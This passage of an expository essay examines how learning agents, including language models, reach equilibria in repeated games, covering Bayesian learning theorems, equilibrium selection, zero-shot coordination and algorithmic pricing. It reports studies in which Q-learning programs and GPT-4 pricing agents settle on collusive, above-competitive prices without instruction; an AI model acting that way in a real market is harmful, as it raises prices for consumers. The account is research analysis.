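If both players go on cooperating, player 1's beliefs develop like this:

| Cooperative rounds seen | Always defect | Coin-tosser | Grim trigger | Forecast of cooperation next round |
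|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Player 1's forecasts must become accurate. After $n$ cooperative rounds, the product of the probabilities that player 1 gave to player 2's actual moves is $0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5^n$, which never falls below 0.2, the weight player 1 initially put on player 2's true strategy. If player 1 kept giving cooperation a probability of 0.95 or less, the product would shrink towards zero. So player 1 can be badly surprised only a limited number of times. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extends this conclusion to opponents who randomise.

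Player 1 then chooses its best response to these beliefs. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the payoffs used before, this is either to defect from the start or to play grim trigger. Grim trigger earns 3 against grim trigger, 2.73 against the coin-tosser and 0.9 against constant defection, which averages 1.87 under player 1's prior. Constant defection earns 1.4, 3 and 1 against the same strategies, for an average of 1.68. So player 1 plays grim trigger. If player 2 has the same beliefs about player 1, it also plays grim trigger, a strategy to which each player gave a 20% probability. They cooperate forever, and their strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game.

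If both players had started with prior probabilities of 68% for constant defection, 30% for the coin-tosser and 2% for grim trigger, constant defection would have been the better plan, by 1.61 to 1.49. They would have settled on mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium. So the prior affects which of a repeated game's many equilibria the learners reach.

Once forecasts are accurate, a best response to them is close to a best response to what the opponent will actually do. But players' forecasts become accurate only about what happens in play. A player who always defects never learns how its opponent would respond to cooperation, and may be wrong about it forever. The players' actual strategies therefore need not form an equilibrium, and Kalai and Lehrer prove only that their play comes to look like the play of an ε-equilibrium. One can construct such an equilibrium by changing the players'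 strategies so that the others react to each player's deviations as that player believes they would. Nobody deviates, so the visible play stays almost the same, but no player could now gain more than ε by deviating. Two trading agents could therefore appear to play an equilibrium for years even though one of them could earn more with a move it has never tried.

### Why the beliefs may not fit together

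In the example, each player's best response was one of the strategies the other had considered. Larger families of strategies can also have this property. One such family contains every strategy that cooperates up to some round and then defects, and that punishes any earlier defection forever. A player who expects the other to defect from round 10 onward wants to defect from round 9 onward, which is also a strategy in the family.

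Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not use. In a simple example of Nachbar's, two players of matching pennies each believe that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Player 1, who wins if the pennies match, then shows heads whenever it estimates that player 2's probability of heads is above one half, and tails when the estimate is below. This strategy depends on the history of play, so player 2, who expects a fixed probability, has ruled it out. Player 1 has likewise ruled out player 2's best response.

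Adding these best responses to the list of possible strategies changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best responses again. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) proved that for a large class of games, no beliefs meet all three of these conditions: the players can learn to predict any strategies in the set they consider, the set contains best responses to their beliefs, and the set is diverse enough that coordination is not assumed in advance.

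The proof uses an opponent that Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In the different-server game, suppose player 1 uses a deterministic strategy. A diverse set of strategies also contains one for player 2 that nearly always sends its job to the same server as player 1. If player 1 can learn to predict any strategy in the set, it will eventually predict these collisions, so its own strategy, which keeps leading to them, can't be a best response.

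Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the evil twin also hurts itself, because it misses every deadline too. Two players who both optimise and predict each other correctly would never produce this sequence of collisions, so they don't need to be able to learn it. Norman proves that it is enough for players to learn to predict the path their own near-optimal play produces. If they also keep playing near-best responses to their beliefs along this path, their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-equilibrium.

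This removes the conflict in many coordination games, but not in matching pennies, where an opponent benefits from always beating you. Norman separates the two kinds of game by comparing two payoffs. The first is what a player gets by making its best reply to an opponent that mixes its actions to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. The second is the most a player can get by committing to a single action in advance, if the opponent then chooses its own best reply and breaks any ties against the player. These payoffs are 1/2 and 1 in the different-server game, and 0 and −1 in matching pennies. The conflict persists, at least if the players are impatient enough, in games where the second payoff is lower than the first for every player, which also include rock-paper-scissors.

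Norman also shows that the prior can be very crude. In a coordination game, where players succeed by choosing the same action, each player can start by assigning equal probability to every strategy that remembers at most a fixed number of rounds. If this number is large enough, the players have near-optimal strategies that lead them to coordinate and that they can learn to predict. But they must know a limit on each other's memory, because without one an opponent could always start behaving in a new way.

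Nachbar's theorem also allows learners with incompatible beliefs to end up near equilibrium. In a noisy version of fictitious play, the players approach the equilibrium of matching pennies even though they aren't fully rational and wrongly believe that they face fixed probabilities.

### A class of agents that contains its own best responses

Satisfying Kalai and Lehrer's condition in general requires a rich set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set. If the strategies are computer programs that predict each other by simulation, program A has to simulate program B while B simulates A, so neither ever finishes. Even a perfect predictor would face a version of the liar's paradox, since a program could use the predictor to find out its own next action and then do the opposite.

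*Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids the paradox with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program can ask whether another program, or the program itself, will output heads with a probability above 50%. The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is higher or lower, but may answer at random if it is exactly 50%. Suppose a program asks this question about itself and does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs heads exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The paper proves that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

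*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this device to construct a class of environments that can contain other agents as powerful as the learner. An agent with the oracle can compute the Bayesian best response to any suitable prior over this class. An agent that starts with such a prior therefore assigns some probability to facing agents like itself.

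In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, and supplied the proof. Bayesian players converge to ε-equilibrium play, including in matching pennies, if they know the repeated game they are playing and their beliefs cover every strategy computable with the oracle. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart there, one that never takes an action the random strategy would almost never take. The oracle allows strategies that have no such counterpart.

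Ordinary Bayesian learners that don't know the game can get stuck because they may consider exploration too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. They prove that these agents also come to play approximate best responses to each other in any computable game.

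No real agent has such an oracle, although a program can approximate a suitable one. Its answers get arbitrarily close to the right ones, but the program cannot determine how close they are. A more serious problem is that all the players must use the same oracle. Many different oracles are consistent, so sharing one is already a form of coordination. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. For agents from competing companies, the construction shows that compatible beliefs are possible, but not how the agents would come to hold them.

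Agents that satisfy the condition can also converge to something other than Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, whereas Nash equilibrium holds the others' strategies fixed while one player considers a change. These agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds best to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with the others'.

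### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose a best response to their beliefs, but language models often don't. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, therefore proposes a model in which the agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and plays a best response to it.

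This costs the agent little once it is fairly sure of its opponent's strategy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $p_k$ is the probability of hypothesis $k$, the expected loss compared with a true best response is at most

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 ,$$

which is the probability that two independent draws would give different hypotheses. After five cooperative rounds in the earlier example, $D$ is about 0.09. Even disagreement between draws is harmless if the hypotheses would lead to the same payoffs from then on, whatever the agent did.

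Kang proves that if all the agents eventually play near-best responses to their beliefs, and learn to predict the path of play, then their play approaches that of an ε-equilibrium for the rest of the game. Agents that sample in the way described achieve this under several further assumptions:

- The game is outside the class in which Norman found that the conflict persists. A defender who guards one of two systems and an attacker who picks one to attack are playing matching pennies, so the theorem doesn't cover them.
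- Each agent considers a finite menu of opponent strategies, which includes the one the opponent is really using.
- Experience eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would call for different play.
- Each agent carries out the plan it has selected.

The second assumption brings back the grain-of-truth problem. If the opponent also samples, its true strategy is the whole procedure of updating, drawing and responding. While it is still unsure, it behaves randomly unless every hypothesis it might draw leads to the same reply. The menus in Kang's experiments contain only deterministic strategies, so they usually can't include the opponent's. The theorem shows that sampling need not prevent convergence, but it assumes that the agents' beliefs are compatible in the way Nachbar showed to be difficult.

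### What the experiments with Qwen show

Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, against a copy of itself in five repeated games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they were:

- battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes
- a promotion game between two sellers, who can also start a price war
- a Samaritan game, in which one player decides whether to help another who may shirk
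- a lemons game, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The copies saw each other's actions but could not talk. Kang ran each condition 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

The model used one of three decision rules. Under the direct rule, it chose an action with its reasoning switched off. Under the predict-then-act rule, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose an action. Under the sampling rule, it picked a label for the opponent's strategy from the menu. The surrounding procedure then simulated several candidate strategies against that strategy and selected the one that did best.

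The first test counted an action pair as a success if it belonged to a one-round equilibrium or to a chosen cooperative equilibrium. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that the direct rule scored 0% in the lemons game. This is a lenient test. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes.

The second test counted only the cooperative equilibrium as a success. In the prompt, Kang described this equilibrium and told each agent that its opponent might well follow it. In a third experiment, Kang also hid the payoffs, so each agent had to infer its own from noisy observations. The table shows how often play matched the cooperative equilibrium.

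| Game | Direct, known payoffs | Predict-then-act, known payoffs | Sampling, known payoffs | Direct, hidden payoffs | Predict-then-act, hidden payoffs | Sampling, hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotion | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
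| Lemons | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The large difference between the rules fits the theory. An agent that looks only one move ahead has no reason to give up a gain now for cooperation later, while one that simulates whole strategies does. When payoffs were hidden, the sampling rule still reached the target about three quarters of the time, although each agent's list of possible payoffs always included the true ones.

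Kang concludes that stable outcomes in markets run by AI agents can emerge from the agents' own reasoning, without special training for all of them, but the experiments only weakly support this. Both players had the same weights, the same planning procedure and the same description of what to expect, so the experimenter supplied much of the coordination that independent agents would have to achieve themselves. Kang fairly describes the second test as a check on whether the model can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. The test does not examine how agents would come to hold such beliefs about a stranger.

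Much of the agents' success also depended on the planning procedure. Without it, the same model almost never reached the cooperative target, even though the prompt described that target. Getting every company in a market to add this procedure to its agent would take nearly as much agreement as getting them all to use the same training, which Kang considers impractical. The reported scores cover only the actions that the agents took. A cooperative equilibrium depends on what would happen after a defection, and matching the cooperative path doesn't show that the agents would have punished one.

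A better test would pair models from different developers, give them different menus and no shared target, and then replace one with an agent trained to exploit the other.

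## Which equilibrium will agents reach when there are several?

In Kang's experiments, the prompt described a cooperative equilibrium and told each agent that the other might well follow it. Agents seldom get such help. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection.

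### The better equilibrium and the safer one

In the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which both players hunt the stag is payoff dominant, meaning it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. But hunting hares always yields 3 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other player will do the same with probability above 3/4. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and gives each action even odds, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from hares.

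John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten turned this idea of safety into a criterion called risk dominance. They multiply the losses the two players would each suffer by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. A player who deviates alone loses 4 − 3 = 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 − 0 = 3 from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9. The hare equilibrium is therefore risk dominant, although it gives both players a lower payoff.

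Learning can favour the safer equilibrium too. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that the equilibrium conditions do not determine which equilibrium a population will reach, and that evolutionary game theorists therefore specify how the population adjusts. Suppose that members of a large population play the stag hunt in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever action currently earns more. Everyone ends up hunting the stag if more than 75% of them do so at the start, and hunting hares if fewer than 75% do.

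Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) presents a theory that picks exactly one equilibrium in every finite game. Where the two criteria conflict, it puts payoff dominance first and so recommends the stag. Harsanyi later dropped that priority, so he and Selten no longer agreed on a single theory. A theory of this kind would supply the unique prediction that Nash's argument about rational players needs, but only if all the players accept the same theory. It also has to treat identical players identically, so in the different-server game it can only recommend that each agent toss a coin, which makes the agents collide half the time.

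People often do better than that because they use information that the payoffs leave out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place. Any place would do as long as both chose it, and many people chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. The two scheduling agents could also use one, such as giving server 1 to the company whose name comes first in the alphabet, if both happened to think of that rule.

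### What repetition does to the prediction

Repeating a game usually adds equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can threaten to defect forever after any defection. With a discount factor of δ, a defector then gets a discounted average payoff of at most 5 − 4δ per round instead of 3, so cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

The same threat can sustain much less equal arrangements. Suppose both players cooperate for two rounds, then player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and this cycle repeats forever. If either player departs from the pattern, both defect permanently. Player 1 averages (3 + 3 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.67 per round and player 2 averages (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. Player 2 is most tempted to defect in the round just before player 1 defects. Even then, following the pattern is better for player 2 if δ is at least 0.75, because permanent defection yields only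 1 per round.

The folk theorem generalises this example. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the others can hold it down to. With three or more players, a mild technical condition is also needed to make the punishments credible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1, so every feasible pair of payoffs in which both averages exceed 1 is possible.

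Predicting that two patient agents will play an equilibrium therefore hardly narrows down how they will behave, but it does rule some things out. Neither agent can average a payoff below 1, and agents that cooperate must have strategies that would punish defection. An agent that cooperates whatever happens is not part of any equilibrium, because the other could gain by defecting without being punished.

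Risk dominance can narrow the choice a little. If the players consider only two strategies, constant defection and cooperation backed by permanent punishment, they are in a stag hunt. A player who alone leaves the cooperative equilibrium loses 3 − (5 − 4δ) = 4δ − 2, and one who alone leaves the defecting equilibrium loses 1 − δ. Cooperation is risk dominant when 4δ − 2 exceeds 1 − δ, or δ > 3/5. When δ is between 1/2 and 3/5, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a player does better by trying it only if they are more than 50% confident that the other will cooperate, whereas at δ = 0.9 about 6% is enough.

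### Agents trained apart

An agent trained by self-play learns one way of playing. Where several would work equally well, chance events early in training can decide which one it learns. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and help each other with a limited supply of hints about colours and ranks. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that learns to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". This works well between partners who trained together but fails with anyone else. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) compared 30 separate training runs on a tiny version of Hanabi and found that agents that had learned different conventions miscoordinated. The copies of DORA from separate runs had the same problem in Diplomacy.

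A method called other-play removes some of these private conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two partners who train together can agree on it. But two agents from separate runs have a 1/9 chance of choosing the same lever, so they earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth.

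Other-play finds the odd lever by training each agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the expected payoff that the two players share when they use policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping any of the nine equal levers. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, while other-play maximises

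$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\bigl(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\bigr),$$

the average payoff when a random relabelling φ scrambles the partner's policy. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now meets a partner whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one of its kind.

In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable but the ranks are not, because players must play the cards of each colour in order. Other-play therefore shuffles the colours during training. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that the resulting agents tend to hint a card's rank to show that it is safe to play. Hu and colleagues found that their agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. For a time, other-play had the best Hanabi score for partners that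 had not trained together.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if one developer uses other-play, the partner's developer can do no better than to use it too, so it is an equilibrium for both to use it. The developers then have to coordinate on a training method instead of on an equilibrium in each game. This helps because one agreement can cover many games, but the developers still have to reach that agreement, and someone has to list each game's symmetries. Other-play also ignores labels, which people use to find focal points.

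*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a set of small cooperative games to test whether language models' ability to read labels lets them find focal points easily. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair 5. She can also signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, without reducing the payoff, but they have never agreed on what the light means. Either player can also end the game for a payoff of 1 or less.

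If Bob is as likely to misread the signal as to read it correctly, guessing earns the pair 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall. Many models used the light instead. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any code was arbitrary but still decided that "on" would usually mean the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was the dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 guaranteed by removing the wall.

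More capable models were not reliably better at this. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always chose the safe option, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning led some models to choose the safe option more often and made others more inclined to imagine a shared convention. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. It then switched the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from the signal.

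Labels can also create rival focal points. In another of the games, the description made one choice stand out while the game's structure favoured a different one, and programs written by the models chose inconsistently between them. The researchers' remedy is to give all agents the same short text of general principles for coordinating with strangers. With this text, the models in the cat-and-dog game consistently chose the safe 5. Like other-play, this remedy depends on developers all adopting it in advance.

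Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a convention without such an agreement. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli randomly paired language-model agents in populations of 24 to 200. The two agents in each pair picked a name from the same list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations came to use a single name. Some names became the convention more often than others even when agents tested alone had no preference between them, so tests of one agent may not predict which convention a population will reach. A small group of agents that always used a different name could also make a population switch to that name after it had settled on another.

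### Pricing algorithms

Regulators have worried most about pricing. Two competing sellers are in much the same position as the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each can gain by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. By the folk theorem, competitive prices and high prices can both be equilibria if the sellers are patient. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Their margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted them too, but did not change significantly when a station adopted them alone.

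In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in simulations that simple programs can arrive at high prices by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each action in each situation and updates one entry at a time. Each of two sellers chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs chose prices at random at first, and did so less often as the session went on. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

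On the study's profit scale, 0% is the profit in the equilibrium of a single round, and 100% is what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 1,000 sessions each, average profits were between 70% and 90%. With three firms instead of two, profits in the main setting fell from 85% to 64%, and with four they fell to 56%. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

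Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment keeps these prices up. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which can't punish, stayed close to the competitive price. In about half the sessions in the main setting, each program played a best response to the other, at least in the situations that arose.

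The rival explanation is that the programs charge high prices only because they have not learned that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses the standard terms, calling collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it and "spurious" if the programs have merely missed a profitable price cut. If one firm bought better software, only genuine collusion would survive, because undercutting would be unprofitable for that software too.

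Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and then froze their strategies. Prices ended up about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study. But a seller can undercut for more than one round, so the researchers calculated each program's exact best response to its partner, allowing any sequence of prices. Switching to it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

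This is hard to reconcile with equilibrium in half the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test looked only for gains from changing one price and then returning to the learned strategy. If so, it could miss a profitable plan that takes several rounds. Differences in training explain part of the gap, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped every run after two million rounds instead of waiting for strategies to settle. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but a 10.4% gain is still far from equilibrium.

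They also question whether the price drop after a cut is a punishment, because the programs reacted the same way when a partner raised its price. I find this less persuasive, since a strategy that punishes every departure from the usual prices can be part of an equilibrium. Better evidence comes from a test in which they paired the programs with an opponent that cooperated until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it and lost its cooperation.

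In about nine pairs out of ten, the two frozen strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also suggests that Q-learning programs may simply drift back after a shock. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They found that after a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which they consider hard to explain as a mechanical return to the earlier prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise describes its learned algorithm as one that punishes deviations and then forgives them. The same price path can fit both descriptions, drift and punishment. The best-response calculation doesn't depend on how the reaction is described. It shows that the reaction usually deters a single price cut but not a well-planned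 series of cuts.

The programs had also learned to collude only with the partners they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained programs, profits fell from 85% to about 20% on their scale. As the programs kept learning, they recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with learning switched off, rematching reduced prices from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Programs that firms train separately are therefore unlikely to collude at first, though they may learn to if they keep adjusting in the market.

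Frick's programs, which used a neural-network method called soft actor-critic, learned faster. They could reach high prices within about 50,000 rounds, although their average profit gain was only about 30%. Frick found that one-round price cuts were unprofitable in 36% of cases, and interprets these as cases where high prices were mutual best responses. That interpretation calls for caution, because nearly all the pairs in the Q-learning audit passed the same test and only one was in equilibrium. Frick also tried PPO, the general-purpose training method that did well in zero-sum games. It reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 rounds, but this was a clear case of spurious collusion because it charged high prices whatever the other seller did.

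The high prices set by Q-learning programs are well established, but the evidence now favours a failure to learn over a true equilibrium as the explanation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude, as one would expect if the others had simply failed to discover profitable price cuts. However, constant exploration would also disrupt genuine cooperation, so this result doesn't settle the matter. The same survey found little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

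### Language models that set prices

Firms can use a language model without training it for their market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, its sales and profits, and the notes it had made in the previous round. It was told to seek the highest long-run profit, in a prompt that didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was an AI.

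The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. In one, they told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The researchers report similar results when the agents ran on different algorithms and when the agents used the newer GPT-5.2.

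To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. So what the agents write about price wars affects what they charge, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans used that term.

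The agents had never trained together in this market, so a private convention from joint training can't explain these prices. They may instead have all learned from their training text to expect that price cuts start price wars, and this shared expectation could work like a focal point. That is my inference, and Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training causes the behaviour. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that agents built on language models can also hold back from competing when sellers choose quantities instead of prices.

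It is less clear that the high prices are an equilibrium. Fish and colleagues found that agents lowered their prices after a competitor did, which is consistent with punishment, but the average response was weak. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, a competitor's price cut of 1 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the next round. Agents also tended to stay near their own previous price (with a coefficient of 0.48 on that price), so a permanent cut of 1 would eventually bring a response of about 0.10/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.2. At the monopoly price, a seller gains from a small permanent cut unless its competitor matches it in full. Taken literally, these averages imply that a patient seller could have profited by undercutting, though the agents may respond more strongly to large cuts than to the small changes that make up most of the data.

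## What do language-model agents do in games whose equilibria are known?

A repeated market has so many equilibria that it is hard to tell whether pricing agents are playing one of them. In simpler games, researchers can work out the equilibrium beforehand and check whether language models play it. The researchers describe the game in a prompt, state the payoffs as points or profits, and record what the model chooses.

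A model that departs from equilibrium may have reasoned badly, chosen the best response to a move it wrongly expected from its opponent, or pursued something other than points, such as a fair result. The choice of game can rule out some of these explanations. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns more points whatever the other player does, so wrong beliefs about the other player cannot explain why a model cooperates.

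The last explanation is hard to rule out in any game, because the prompt doesn't reveal a model's real payoffs. Suppose a model values each point its opponent gets at θ times a point of its own. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3θ and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5θ and defecting is worth 1 + θ. If θ is above 2/3, cooperation is better in both cases. Two such models that cooperate are in equilibrium, though not in the game that the prompt describes. A suitable θ can explain almost any choice afterwards, so the explanation is informative only if the same θ also predicts the model's choices in other games.

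### The last round of a prisoner's dilemma

If a prisoner's dilemma lasts a known number of rounds, both players defect in every round in equilibrium. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in the round before therefore brings no later reward, so both defect then too. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of the games in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in close to 100% of first rounds and 57% of tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

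Only GPT-5 Nano played close to the equilibrium, but that was not always a good strategy. Some of the opponents were fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous action. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Constant defection, the equilibrium strategy, earns only 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro played closest to the points-maximizing strategy against such opponents.

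Claude's last-round cooperation is harder to explain. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He also says they may not be inclined to apply backward induction, but the last round doesn't require any. The player only has to notice that defecting scores 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. A model as capable as Opus 4.6 can do that, so something besides the stated points probably influenced its choice.

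It doesn't follow that the model has a stable concern for the other player. Models that cooperated more also tended to trust more in a game about lending money, as expected if θ were a fixed trait. But Affonso found that when models bargained with each other, the more cooperative ones did not demand less. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models' consistent preferences failed to work as incentives, which is another reason not to infer a model's payoffs in every setting from its choices in one.

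In Affonso's headline comparison, Opus 4.6 has an average cooperation rate of 71.5% and GPT-5 Nano has one of 1.5%. The rates are based on 56 to 616 trials per model, so some are much less certain than others.

Cooperation rates vary widely between model versions. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o to 39% with GPT-4.1 and 6% with GPT-5, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. A company that upgrades its agent can't assume the new version will cooperate with partners as often as the old one did.

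Older models reacted differently to a known ending. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, in a public goods game. Four players get 20 tokens each per round, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6. In equilibrium nobody contributes, although each player would get 32 tokens instead of 20 if everyone contributed everything. People usually start by contributing about half, then contribute less as the rounds go on. The Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose.

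The models cooperated more when the prompt said the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt pointed it out. Teo concludes that the models recall how to play finite games in general instead of working backward from the end of this one. Gemini 3 suddenly defected in round ten, which suggests that some newer models do consider the exact round.

### Competition and coordination

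In competitive games, Affonso's 25 models differed much less. They came close to the equilibrium mix in matching pennies. They also bid close to their true value in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy.

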